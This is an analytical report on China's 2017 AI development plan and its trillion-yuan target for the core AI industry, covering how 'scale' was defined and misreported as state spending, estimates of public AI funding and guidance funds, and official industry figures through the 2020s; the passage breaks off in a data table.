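# China's 2017 target of a trillion-yuan core AI industry by 2030

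## What the 2017 plan set as its targets

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan for developing artificial intelligence up to 2030. The plan covers topics from smart courts to brain-inspired chips, but it is best known for its target that the "scale" of China's core AI industry should exceed 1 trillion yuan by 2030. *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), on the government's English-language website, converted this to $147.8 billion, which foreign coverage soon rounded to $150 billion. The plan also set a target of 10 trillion yuan for the "related industries" that the planners expected AI to stimulate. Chinese officials now say that the core industry passed 1 trillion yuan in 2025, five years early. Judging that claim requires knowing what "scale" measures.

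### The document and its standing

The State Council completed the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. Within two weeks, a group of specialists on Chinese technology policy had translated it into English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). In a notice at the start of the Chinese original, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), the State Council asks provincial governments and its own ministries and agencies to carry out the plan conscientiously.

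At a press briefing the day after the plan's release, the vice-minister of science and technology, Li Meng, said that the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership, had approved it along with the State Council (State Council Information Office, 2017, transcript). Li also called it a "guiding document" (指导性文件). State Council plans usually give a general direction and leave ministries and local governments to devise the concrete measures, as in the Beijing case in DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020). In *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence*, Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2020) called the 2017 plan a highly incentivised "wish list", since the central government expected firms and local governments to do the actual innovating.

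In Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Rogier Creemers, one of the plan's translators, compared it to a list for Santa but warned against dismissing it as a paper exercise. He argued that officials use real political capital to draft such a document and that considerable resources would follow.

The State Council did not say how much public money would go into the plan. The industry targets are the only sums in yuan in the document. In the section on funding, the State Council told officials to increase fiscal support, use existing government investment funds and draw in private capital, under a heading that describes the arrangement as "guided by the financial administration and dominated by the market". It did not set a yearly schedule or divide the cost between Beijing and the provinces. At the briefing, a reporter from the state news agency Xinhua asked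 about the funding or the research directions of the major national AI research project that goes with the plan. The officials listed research topics and contributors (central government, local governments, firms and private investors) but gave no figure.

### Six numbers

The State Council set a pair of industry targets for each of three years. All six are minimums.

| Year | Core AI industry | Yearly growth since previous target | Related industries | Yearly growth since previous target |
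|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | above 150 billion yuan | – | above 1 trillion yuan | – |
| 2025 | above 400 billion yuan | about 22% | above 5 trillion yuan | about 38% |
| 2030 | above 1 trillion yuan | about 20% | above 10 trillion yuan | about 15% |

The plan does not state growth rates, but its targets imply them. For the core industry, going from 150 to 400 billion yuan in five years means multiplying by 2.67, or growing 22% a year. The core industry's implied growth is fast and nearly steady, while growth in the related industries is very fast at first and then drops by more than half. The ratio of the related industries' target to the core target also varies, from 6.7 in 2020 to 12.5 in 2025 and 10 in 2030. The plan does not explain why the related industries' targets are 1, 5 and 10 trillion yuan. The sequence looks more like a choice of round numbers, though the planners may have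 had a model in which AI spreads through the wider economy mainly in the early 2020s.

The plan's 2020 target was for the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan in scale and drive the scale of related industries past 1 trillion yuan (带动相关产业规模超过1万亿元). DigiChina's English translation has caused some confusion because it says the scale of the core industry will exceed 150 billion yuan, "and exceeding 1 trillion RMB as driven by the scale of related industries" (RMB is another name for the yuan). This can be misread as saying that related industries would drive the core industry itself to a trillion yuan in 2020. The State Council used the same verb, 带动 ("drive"), for 2025 and 2030, but the translators left it out and wrote only that the scale of related industries will exceed 5 trillion and then 10 trillion yuan.

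The phrase is ambiguous even in Chinese. It could mean that the related industries should reach a total of 1 trillion yuan, or that AI should add 1 trillion to what they would have sold anyway. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* contains both readings, giving the 2020 target as an "expansion in related industries of more than 1 trillion yuan" and the 2030 target as a level of 10 trillion a year. The State Council also did not specify whether the total for related industries includes the core AI industry.

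### How big was the industry in 2017?

The State Council gave no starting point for its targets. Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, wrote in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) that the 2020 target would be a tenfold increase in three years. He based this on an estimate of about 15 billion yuan for 2017 by the market-research firm iiMedia, which had put the industry at 10 billion the year before. Caixin Global had made the same comparison when the plan came out.

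Growing tenfold in three years means growing about 115% a year, so the industry would have had to more than double every year until 2020 and then slow abruptly to 22% a year. The slowdown is so sharp that the starting figure and the 2020 target may not measure the same thing. Ding warned that the State Council might have started from a different estimate.

An earlier government plan gives some support to that suspicion. The "Internet Plus" plan for AI (*“互联网+”人工智能三年行动实施方案*), which covered 2016 to 2018, set a goal for 2018 of an AI market on the order of 100 billion yuan. Growth from 100 billion in 2018 to 150 billion in 2020 would be 22% a year, the same pace that the 2017 plan implies for the following five years. The match may be a coincidence. The earlier goal is only an order of magnitude, and it concerns the "market application scale" of AI, which may well include more than the core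 industry. Still, it shows how heavily the tenfold figure depends on iiMedia's count. A broader count in 2017 would have made the 2020 target look much less ambitious.

### Scale, value added and investment

The State Council expressed all six targets in terms of 规模, "scale", which it did not define. Caixin Global translated the 2030 core target as "annual revenue", while the government's own summary, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development*, has "total output value". Ding preferred "gross output", meaning an industry's sales to final users plus its sales to other industries. These terms mean nearly the same thing, since gross output mainly measures sales or revenue for most industries, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). GDP instead sums value added, which is gross output minus the inputs that an industry buys and uses up in production.

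To illustrate the difference, suppose a firm sells speech-recognition software, and its customers pay it 100 million yuan in one year. It spends 60 million on things it buys from other firms and uses up within the year, such as cloud computing, electricity and labelled recordings. It also spends 30 million on new servers, and a city government's fund provides 5 million of that.

If scale means revenue, the firm's scale is 100 million yuan. Its value added is 40 million yuan, and its investment is 30 million, including 5 million of public money from a city fund. Ten thousand such firms would bring the core industry to the 2030 threshold of 1 trillion yuan, with 400 billion yuan of value added and 50 billion of public money. They would still reach 1 trillion yuan if each had borrowed its 5 million from a bank instead. A revenue target is therefore not a spending pledge, because the state could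 meet it while spending a great deal or almost nothing.

Adding up companies' revenue also counts some money twice. If a software company buys cloud computing from another company in the core AI industry, that sale enters the total once directly and again as part of the software's price. So dividing the trillion yuan by China's GDP does not give AI's share of the economy.

### Where the core ends

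The plan sets separate totals for core and related industries but doesn't define the boundary between them. It contains no list of products, no industry codes and no rule for classifying a company that does several things. Ding called the boundary "fuzzy" and thought the most credible candidate for a definition was in the "Internet Plus" plan, where the ministries had separated "core AI technologies" from eight other types of technology. The core group contained basic research in fields such as deep learning, basic hardware and software such as chips and sensors, and applied research in areas such as computer vision. It excluded smart vehicles, wearable devices and robots.

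Li Meng's answer at the July briefing suggests a different reading of "core". Asked which industries the new AI industries would include, Li described three layers, according to the State Council Information Office transcript. The first was the new fields that AI itself creates, where Li listed smart robots and smart vehicles alongside face recognition. The second was the upgrading of traditional industries such as manufacturing, farming and logistics, and the third was the conversion of individual companies. Li did not call the first layer "core", so the two schemes need not conflict, but the natural reading is that this layer is the core industry. The State Council's own chapter on emerging AI industries has a similar list that also includes virtual-reality displays, smart watches and a new generation of smartphones.

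On Ding's reading, a self-driving car belongs to the related industries, and only its general-purpose parts, such as the chip, count as core. If the first layer is the core, the whole car might count, and perhaps phones too. A statistician could defend either reading, but the core target is far easier to reach if cars and phones count.

Later guidance did not obviously clarify the target for the core industry. In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which now announces the official figures for the core industry, issued an action plan for 2018–2020, available in English as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). The action plan set precise targets for products, such as that software translating between Chinese and English should be more than 85% accurate by 2020 and that face-recognition systems should detect more than 97% of faces in complex moving scenes, but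 its four overall goals include no total in yuan. The State Council had ordered annual and mid-term assessments of the 2017 plan and set up an office in the science ministry to push it forward, but it had not named anyone to measure the industry's size.

### Competition and the market

The plan's language about its purpose is mixed, but some of it supports the idea of an AI race. In the first paragraph, the State Council gave as one aim "to build China’s first-mover advantage" in AI, and a few lines later it called AI "a new focus of international competition", in DigiChina's translation. The trillion-yuan target appears in a paragraph on industrial competitiveness, which is to reach a world-leading level by 2030.

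One of the plan's four basic principles is "Market-Dominant". Companies are to choose the technical routes and play the main role in setting product standards, while the government plans, guides, regulates and offers policy support. The preceding principle invokes the socialist system's ability "to concentrate forces to do major undertakings". The State Council did not explain how officials should weigh the two principles against each other.

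The State Council claimed that China led the world in voice and visual recognition, but conceded that it trailed developed countries overall and lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. This is consistent with the plan's competitive passages, since a government that believes it is behind has good reason to want to catch up.

At the briefing, a reporter from Phoenix Television asked what the plan meant for challenging US dominance. Li replied that China had issued it to meet its own economic and social needs, not to challenge any country. A vice-minister would probably have said so in any case, so the answer is weak evidence about motives. Li also said that in the national research project, the government would take on the core, major and forward-looking parts and leave the rest to companies.

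## How the figures were reported and used abroad

Some foreign outlets reported the core target correctly in July 2017. Quartz wrote of plans "to create an industry of $150 billion", and the trade publication Data Center Dynamics wrote of "a domestic industry worth nearly $150 billion". Other outlets misreported the target size of the industry as a government budget. These articles are only examples, so they don't show which reading was more common.

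### Industry size as government spending

The clearest misreading appeared on the day of the plan's release. The Next Web's *China says it’ll be world AI leader by 2025* (2017) said the Chinese government would raise its spending on core AI programmes to $22 billion within a few years and to almost $60 billion a year by 2025. At the exchange rate of the time, those sums match the plan's targets for the size of the core AI industry, 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 400 billion yuan by 2025. The article seems to have presented these industry targets as government spending.

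RADII's *AI Builds Up in China, Divides US Tech Titans*, published a few days later, concluded from the goal of world leadership that "they will spend to get there". It cited a South China Morning Post report that official forecasts put AI-related industry at 26% of China's GDP by 2030. A forecast of an industry's share of GDP does not show how much the state will spend, and this one may not have been official. The consulting firm PwC had estimated that AI would add the equivalent of 26.1% of GDP to China's economy by 2030, a figure that Matt Sheehan cites in MacroPolo's *How China’s Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018).

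The confusion between the $150 billion industry and public spending is understandable, because there were also reports of government funding. Data Center Dynamics relayed a New York Times report that China was preparing a multibillion-dollar national investment initiative for start-ups, research and "moonshot" projects. The Times cited two unnamed academics who had advised the government. The city of Tianjin had announced $5 billion in funding for the AI industry a month before the plan came out.

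Still, the plan's text alone rules out reading the target as government spending. The State Council used the same word, "scale", for both the core industry and the related industries. If "scale" meant government spending, the plan would commit the state to spending more than 10 trillion yuan, or about $1.5 trillion, on related industries by 2030.

The misread figures are also implausibly large. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019) puts China's reported public spending on research and development in 2018 at about $63 billion, across all fields and both central and local government. The Next Web's figure for AI alone in 2025 was nearly as high.

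### From spending to a race

Treating the target for the industry's size as state spending could also support a longer inference, which few writers spelled out in full. If the state was paying, it was presumably also directing the work, and if it was directing an effort that large and had set a date for leading the world, it must be in a race.

A short article in The Next Web moved from discussing government spending to declaring that "Another Space Race is upon us". Sheehan wrote that Eric Schmidt, for many years Google's chief executive, had cited the plan as proof that China threatened to overtake the United States, and that senior American military leaders had used it similarly. In a later essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, the author recalled that "many interpreted" the plan as China planning its way to AI supremacy from the top down. This is an impression rather than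 a count, but it suggests that the interpretation was familiar.

There were much better reasons than one misread number to see the plan as centrally commanded and as part of a race. China's high-speed rail network was a recent precedent for central command. According to Sheehan, the central government spent about $360 billion in a decade on 13,670 miles of track, more than the rest of the world combined. Lorand Laskai, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, correctly reported the $150 billion as the industry's worth but still described the plan as "old-school centrally guided economic development". Elsa Kania, one of the plan's translators, wrote in her part of the brief by Creemers and colleagues that the plan had "sustained focus and significant funding" and that China might surpass the United States.

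There is also good evidence that Chinese leaders thought in competitive terms. The State Council called AI a new focus of international competition and wrote that developed countries were treating it as "a major strategy to enhance national competitiveness and protect national security". Gregory Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives later examples. A 2018 Tsinghua University study placed China "in a race of 'two giants' with the U.S." That October, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China must be in the front ranks of AI theory and hold the high ground in core technologies.

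None of this evidence depends on the $150 billion. A government that mainly wanted economic growth could have set the same target.

### Early objections

Within two weeks of the plan's release, some specialists objected to its portrayal as part of a race. Rogier Creemers titled his section of the translators' brief "Not a Moonshot, but a Legacy of Central Planning". He argued that the Moon landing had one simple goal, while the AI plan had many, and that some of its passages were there only to placate parts of the bureaucracy. He also thought it was a mistake to see the plan merely as "a Chinese ploy for world domination", because Chinese officials were mostly concerned with domestic problems, such as the healthcare costs of an ageing population and transport in the largest cities.

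In the same brief, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster questioned how much the state would lead. Private companies held the crucial data and could pay for the best researchers, so China might be among the world leaders in several AI applications by 2030 without the plan being the deciding factor. They also doubted that it made much sense to treat "leading in AI" as a single contest, since a company that is unmatched at processing Chinese may not be able to sell the same service in other languages. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* makes the related point that, in the 2020s, industry constraints and government policy have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress.

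In February 2018, Sheehan objected to the idea of central command. Central officials had designed the rail network and state-owned enterprises had largely built it, whereas private technology companies would do most of the work in AI. He thought most observers had focused on the plan's strategic objectives, which take up 530 words in English. The list of tasks runs to 6,704 words and includes maritime robots, parcel sorting and smart fisheries. Sheehan read it as a "wish list" from which ambitious local officials would choose. He made exceptions for AI chips and military projects, where he thought Beijing's control was much more direct.

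Sheehan did write, however, that local governments were pouring "tens of billions of dollars" into AI and that waste and corruption would probably consume tens of billions. Someone can therefore reject the idea of central command and still think public spending was high. How much was spent is a separate question, and the figures most often quoted in Washington were poor evidence for answering it.

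### General Jamieson's $70 billion

Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, the US Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, discussed AI spending in China at an Air Force Association breakfast in July 2018. Military.com's *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quoted her estimate that "total spending on artificial intelligence systems in China" had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. That implies growth of about 80% a year.

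Acharya and Arnold point out that Jamieson did not say whether this spending was on research, or even whether it was government money, and that her method is not public. "Total spending on AI systems" could well include what companies paid for them. Such payments are revenue for the sellers, so the estimate may have measured the size of a market, much as the 2017 plan's targets do.

In the same speech, Jamieson mentioned the plan's 2030 target. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted her describing a future domestic industry "boasting [$]150 billion in cash". She then gave the $12 billion and $70 billion figures "to put this number into perspective". The target is for yearly revenue, most of which goes on wages, supplies and other costs, so the industry would not have that much in cash.

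Jamieson also said, "Go compare what we are spending to what China is spending," according to Defense Daily. The Next Web (2018) reported that she put US spending at a couple of billion dollars. A year later, Dan Wood and Bradley Bowman wrote an op-ed in The Hill comparing the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned for AI research and development in fiscal year 2020. The ratio is more than 17 to 1, but it compares spending by unspecified buyers across China with the research budget of one American department. Acharya and Arnold cite the op-ed as an example of the confusion.

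MIT Technology Review wrote that $70 billion was a number that "floats around Washington" for what the Chinese government would spend on AI, and that its origin was "something of a mystery". The number is hard to believe as a figure for public research money because it exceeds the $63 billion that China reported for public research and development in all fields in 2018. Acharya and Arnold, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated that AI probably accounted for a few billion dollars of that $63 billion.

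### "Tens of billions" and $50 billion

Allen was more careful in his CNAS report than the commentators on Jamieson's estimate were. He acknowledged that China does not disclose total government spending on AI, but thought it was "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars". He based this on commitments by at least two regional governments to invest 100 billion yuan (about $14.7 billion) each. His notes cite news reports about funds in Shanghai and Tianjin.

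The two pledges total about $29 billion, which does amount to tens of billions. But Acharya and Arnold classify both as Chinese guidance funds, which are state-backed investment funds that put in some public money and seek much more from other investors. A fund's announced size is therefore a fundraising target that it may not reach. Shanghai's fund began operating in August 2019 with only a tenth of its target.

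Most guidance funds are meant to spend their capital over up to ten years. If both funds had raised all they hoped for and spent it evenly over a decade, together they would have invested about $3 billion a year, only part of it public. Allen did not say that he meant a yearly figure. The two pledges do not establish his claim, though he may still have been right about the total over many years and all levels of government.

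In May 2024 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, cited another large figure when he presented a proposal for $32 billion of American AI funding. He said that if China was "going to invest $50 billion" and the United States nothing, China would inevitably get ahead. Frierson quotes the remark from Reuters in *Bolstering U.S. AI Superiority*. The quotation includes no source or period for the $50 billion, and it is unclear whether the figure covers private investment. The figure may have no connection with the 2017 plan.

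Frierson objected that such comparisons overlook American private investment. According to figures she cites, AI start-ups raised $213 billion in venture capital in the United States and $82 billion in China between 2013 and 2022. That is a good reason not to compare government budgets alone, but it doesn't show whether the $50 billion figure was right.

### The target in 2025 and 2026

Publications still cite the trillion-yuan target, and the dollar value they give depends on the exchange rate. Sheehan converted it to $160 billion in early 2018. *The Great AI Race* (2025), by the consultancy APCO, gives about $140 billion and correctly presents it as the intended size of the industry.

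Michael Rosen's *The US-China AI war heats up* (Washington Examiner, 2026) gives a different sum, reporting that Beijing seeks a $100 billion AI industry by 2030. It takes this figure from a 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND, along with the fact that Beijing has created an $8.2 billion fund for machine-learning start-ups. Rosen also claims that the Chinese Communist Party "has pumped tens of billions of dollars into AI research" and has outspent even the United States. He cites a study which found that China's total research and development spending had passed America's, at $1.03 trillion against $1.01 trillion.

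These figures only weakly support the claim about AI research. The trillion-dollar totals cover research in every field, and the $100 billion is a target for the industry's size. Only the $8.2 billion is set aside for AI, but it is for investment in start-ups and falls short of "tens of billions". Rosen probably had in mind the RAND study *Full Stack* (Chan, Smith and colleagues, 2025), which attributes most of the growth in Chinese AI to innovation at private technology firms, with help from the state.

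The $100 billion figure is also too low to be the 2017 target. At 2025 exchange rates, it is a little over 700 billion yuan. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, put the core industry above 900 billion yuan in 2024, or about $126 billion, so China would already have passed a $100 billion target for 2030. Even a lower estimate from the China Internet Network Information Center, cited by APCO, put the industry at $97.5 billion by June 2025. Most likely, someone rounded "more than $100 billion" down to $100 billion, though the figure could come from a different target.

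Chinese officials have also repeated the plan's wider target. In March 2026 Zheng Shanjie, the head of China's economic planning agency, said that AI-related industries would be worth more than 10 trillion yuan by the end of the 2026–2030 five-year plan, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026). The 2017 target had the same sum and date, and both figures refer to the size of the industries, not a budget.

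## What studies of public money and local government show

Chinese governments at every level spent money on AI, though the 2017 targets were not a spending pledge. It is hard to establish how much they spent or how far Beijing directed the money. China publishes no total for public spending on AI, so researchers must estimate it from budget reports that rarely mention AI. Acharya and Arnold made such an estimate for 2018, the first full year after the plan came out.

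### Public research spending in 2018

Acharya and Arnold started from the Ministry of Finance's figures for research and development, which cover central and local spending. They then looked for large programmes whose project descriptions they could check, and assumed that AI's share of those programmes was typical.

The figures for basic research come from grants by the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's largest funder of such work. A keyword search found 1,268 AI-related grants for 2018, which made up 3.1% of the grant money. Under the foundation's own categories for its main programme, the share was 1.2% for AI alone and 3.2% for AI and automation together.

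To estimate AI's share of funding for applied research and experimental development, Acharya and Arnold read 40 funding calls from the National Key R&D Programs, which pay for work on practical problems. The calls described 594 sub-projects, of which only 22 explicitly mentioned AI, intelligent systems or methods such as neural networks. Including "smart" systems, autonomy and robotics raised the count to 85. If every sub-project within a programme received equal funding, AI's share of the money was 3% by the narrow count and 13% by the broad one. Acharya and Arnold lowered the second figure to 10%, partly because many of the extra projects probably spent heavily on hardware.

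The defence estimate is much rougher, since China does not publish its military research budget. The finance ministry left 308.8 billion yuan of science and technology spending unexplained. Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of it was military, that 60% went on research and development, and that 1–10% of that portion went on AI.

| Type of research | Total spending in 2018 | Assumed AI share | Estimated AI spending |
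|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64.9 billion yuan | 1–3% | 0.65–2 billion yuan |
| Applied research and experimental development | 371.8 billion yuan | 3–10% | 11–37 billion yuan |
| Defence | up to about 185 billion yuan | 1–10% | 1.8–19 billion yuan |
| All | | | 13.5–57.5 billion yuan ($2.0–8.4 billion) |

Acharya and Arnold rated the total "very low certainty" and asked readers to treat it only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. They meant the separate rows as steps in the calculation, not as findings. Two of their assumptions are especially weak. Both sample programmes are national, so the estimate would be too low if local governments favoured AI more than the central government did. Even the low defence figure treats all the unexplained money as military, which they thought highly unlikely.

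The estimate is still good enough to rule out much larger ones. Public spending on AI research would have reached $20 billion only if AI had received about 22% of all the money in the table, including the military research. Acharya and Arnold had moderate to high confidence that China was not spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research. Their range is similar to American plans for fiscal year 2020, which included $4 billion for the Pentagon and nearly $1 billion for civilian agencies. The estimate is for 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and is no guide to what China spends now.

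### From announced funds to money invested

Public money also reaches AI companies through guidance funds. Acharya and Arnold left these out of their total because the funds buy stakes in businesses, which spend only part of the money on research. Their separate calculation for the funds shows that the final figure can be much smaller than the announced sum.

Acharya and Arnold found 48 guidance funds that seemed to focus on AI, strategic technologies or emerging technologies, with combined fundraising targets of $628 billion. Guidance funds nationwide had raised at most a third of their targets by the end of 2018, so these 48 probably held no more than $209 billion. The national chip fund, which invested unusually fast, was investing about 20% of its capital a year. At that pace, the 48 funds would have invested about $40 billion in 2018. Most of them covered many technologies, so Acharya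 and Arnold assumed that AI's share of their investment was about twice its share of public research. That gave an estimate of $2–8 billion for AI, or at most 1.3% of the $628 billion target, and some of it would have come from private investors.

A later estimate is much higher. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that government guidance funds put $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023, out of $912 billion across all industries. The figure comes from *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which traced investments through up to four layers of funds to the companies that received the money. The funds did most of their investing in the decade to mid-2023. If the AI money followed the same pattern, it averaged about $18 billion a year, more than twice the top of the earlier range for 2018.

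Part of the gap comes from definitions. Beraja and colleagues counted a company as an AI firm if its registered description contained a term such as "robotics", "automation" or "big data". About 1.4 million Chinese firms met this definition, and 9,623 of them received government fund money. All the money invested in such a firm counts towards the $184 billion, whether or not the firm spent it on AI.

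The $184 billion includes capital that state-owned companies and state banks put into these funds, as well as money from government budgets. The two studies disagree about the usual mix. Acharya and Arnold describe a small government contribution that attracts much more from others, while Beraja and colleagues describe the government as the majority contributor. It is safer to describe the $184 billion as money invested under state control than as public spending.

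Even so, it is the best evidence that the state mattered financially. Private investors had put about $110 billion into Chinese AI companies by the end of 2023, and about $360 billion into those in the United States, according to the AI Index totals with the last two years subtracted. Adding the government funds would raise the Chinese total to more than $290 billion, though some investments may appear in both counts and the two definitions of an AI company differ. The American government's AI contracts and grants came to about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI. On these figures, China had less capital than the United States, but the state supplied a far larger share of it.

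### Local governments before and after the plan

Jinghan Zeng (2020), in *China’s Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, argued that the 2017 plan mainly raised existing local schemes to national level. Ten provinces issued 11 AI plans in 2015, and seven issued nine more in 2016. Some provinces issued plans in both years, so 14 had at least one before 2017. All 14 later issued new plans, and in Zeng's view many of these were old schemes under a new label that might attract central support.

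Zeng saw the provinces as rivals that cared about their own growth and gave little thought to geopolitics. They offered similar tax deals, cheap rents and subsidies to the same companies and specialists. In 2018 at least eight provinces and cities held AI conferences and competed for the same famous entrepreneurs as speakers. Four central government agencies also competed for control of AI policy.

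Jeffrey Ding, in an essay for Nesta, added up the targets in local plans and got a core AI industry of 429 billion yuan by 2020, nearly three times the national target of 150 billion. Zeng's sum for 11 provinces was 344 billion. Shanghai's target of 100 billion and Sichuan's of 50 billion together equalled the national target. If Beijing had assigned each province a share of that target, the shares should have added up to roughly 150 billion, so the provinces evidently chose their own numbers, and they had reason to choose big ones.

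Local officials adopted the national plan's categories of core and related industries and its 2020 deadline, which suggests that the plan had some effect. The Nesta essay also credits it with spurring more than 20 provinces to issue at least 30 AI policies by the end of 2018. That is a faster pace than the 20 plans of 2015 and 2016, although the two counts may define an AI policy differently.

Zeng therefore makes a stronger case against central command than against state direction. Local governments are part of the Chinese state, and they accounted for 59% of its spending on science and technology in 2015–2016. When they compete to fulfil a priority Beijing has announced, the state is still steering the industry, even if no single office is in charge. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, describes this as a method China had already used for internet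 businesses. The central government signals what it wants, local governments and private investors work out the details, and some projects succeed while many fail.

The count of 20 plans also makes the order of events look clearer than it is. The central government issued its "Internet Plus" plan for AI in May 2016, so some of that year's provincial plans may have been responses to it. Zeng's example of an early local AI policy was Guangdong's plan for "intelligent manufacturing", which may have been much more about factory equipment than AI.

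Competition for subsidies probably wasted a lot of money. Zeng cites a Deloitte report claiming that "90% or even 99%" of China's AI companies were fake and used the AI label to get state funds. That percentage is hard to take literally, but a local government eager to show a large AI industry has little reason to check closely whether companies deserve the label.

### Newer plans and newer sums

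Beijing's signals have become more specific since 2017. In August 2025 the State Council set out its AI Plus initiative, which aims to spread AI applications across 90% of large parts of the economy by 2030. This adoption target does not show how much anyone will spend. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution testified to a US House committee that the national five-year plan for 2026–2030 makes AI in robots and other machines a major priority (Chan, 2026). The plan also calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American-led export controls, especially on semiconductors.

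State direction is easiest to see in chips. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* puts the national chip fund's three rounds at 138.7 billion, 204 billion and 344 billion yuan, about 687 billion in all. The fund has a clear purpose, though it serves the whole chip industry and not just AI.

In March 2025, China also announced a $138 billion state venture capital fund for AI and other advanced technologies. This was about 1 trillion yuan at that year's exchange rate, which happens to match the 2017 target for the core AI industry. The fund's figure refers to investment, while the target refers to the size of the industry. However, 1 trillion yuan is the announced size of a guidance fund, and AI will get only part of whatever the fund raises.

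The largest recent sum is 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. It appears in a five-year plan for the information and communications industry that MIIT, the industry ministry, published in September 2026. In the China Daily article *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030*, Ma (2026) wrote that "China will invest" this money and converted it to $566 billion. Readers could easily take that for government spending, as some did with the $150 billion in 2017.

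According to a note below the ministry's table of targets, the figure covers telecoms operators and larger internet companies. The main operators are state-owned, so some of the money belongs to the state in a broad sense, but the ministry does not present it as budget spending. Not all of it is for AI, since information infrastructure includes 5G masts and fibre-optic lines. The total for the previous five years was 3.7 trillion yuan, so the new plan implies an increase of less than 3%, though companies may move a lot of money from phone networks to data centres.

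The same plan aims to raise "intelligent computing" capacity, the kind used for AI, from 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 to 9,800 in 2030. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reported that capacity had already reached 2,185 EFLOPS by the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year. Growth of about 40% a year from then on would meet the ministry's target. Because that is well below the current pace, the target is weak evidence of a new state push.

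Local governments still set targets for an industry's output as well. In August 2026 the Shanghai Municipal Government announced a goal of 4 trillion yuan a year for the city's software and information services by 2030, with a focus on AI.

### Company investment in China and the United States

Chinese companies and funds invest much less than American companies. In the April 2026 testimony, Chan said that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, which is more than MIIT expects all of China's telecoms operators and larger internet companies to invest in information infrastructure in five years.

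The gap in private investment has also widened. In 2025 private investors put $285.9 billion into AI companies in the United States and $12.4 billion into AI companies in China, according to Stanford HAI. Chinese government funds made up much of the difference until 2023, if one accepts the broad count of $184 billion. Closing the 2025 gap would have required them to invest more than $270 billion in a single year.

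Singer doubted that the Chinese state could fill such a gap, because growth was slowing and local governments were heavily in debt. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups had fallen to $4.7 billion in the second quarter of 2025, the lowest in a decade. The AI Index shows that private investment in Chinese AI still rose by 32% over the whole year, while American investment rose by 160%.

### Growth with and without the plan

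Budgets and dates can show roughly how much the state spent and who acted first, but not what would have happened without the State Council's plan. The timing of the investment boom suggests the plan had only a limited role, since the boom began before 2017 and the plan did not prevent a slump in 2019. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) dates the rapid growth of government venture capital to 2014 and links it to a reform of the budget law. Beraja and colleagues counted an average of 238 new government funds a year from 2013 to 2018 and 115 a year after that. According to figures that Zeng cites, financing for China's AI industry fell by more than a third in 2019, from 148 billion to 97 billion yuan.

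The target may have steered existing funds towards AI, but the evidence is ambiguous. AI firms received 23% of the money that government funds invested and 21% of what private funds invested. Government funds invested first in about 71% of the AI firms that both kinds of investor backed, so private investors may have been following the state. Or both may have seen the same opportunities, with government funds more willing to invest early.

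AI firms with government backing had increased their software output by around 500% by the end of 2023, more than firms with private backing. But they had started from a much lower level, which makes a high percentage easier to reach. Beraja and colleagues concluded that more evidence was needed to tell whether the innovation justified the cost.

To isolate the effect of the 2017 plan, a researcher would need to compare places it influenced with similar places it did not. China's provinces do not offer an obvious comparison. The 14 that had AI plans before 2017 all issued more afterwards, and given their earlier record, they would probably have issued some of the later plans anyway.

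## What the industry figures show

By the industry ministry's count, China reached the plan's 2030 target for the core AI industry in 2025. Most of the figures behind that claim trace back to CAICT, one of the ministry's research institutes. Part of the rise in those figures seems to come from a change in what CAICT counts.

### The official series

In January 2021 Xinhua reported CAICT's estimate that China's AI industry had grown 15.1% in 2020, to 303.1 billion yuan. That was twice the plan's 2020 target of 150 billion for the core industry. Another count, by the Shenzhen AI Industry Association and reported in Synced's *Shenzhen AI Industry Association White Paper* (2021), was 325.1 billion.

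The industry met the 2025 target soon afterwards. In June 2022 Xiao Yaqing, then the minister of industry and information technology, said that the core industry had exceeded 400 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan* (2022). China Banking News reported that CAICT put the total for 2022 at 508 billion, up 18%, which implies about 430 billion for 2021. Wang's *龙头企业集体亮相 AI创新成果百花齐放* (2023) quotes a vice-minister, Xu Xiaolan, giving a figure of 500 billion in July 2023, which was probably the 2022 total, rounded.

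| Year | Core AI industry (billion yuan) | Origin of the figure | Target in the 2017 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 303.1 | CAICT | above 150 |
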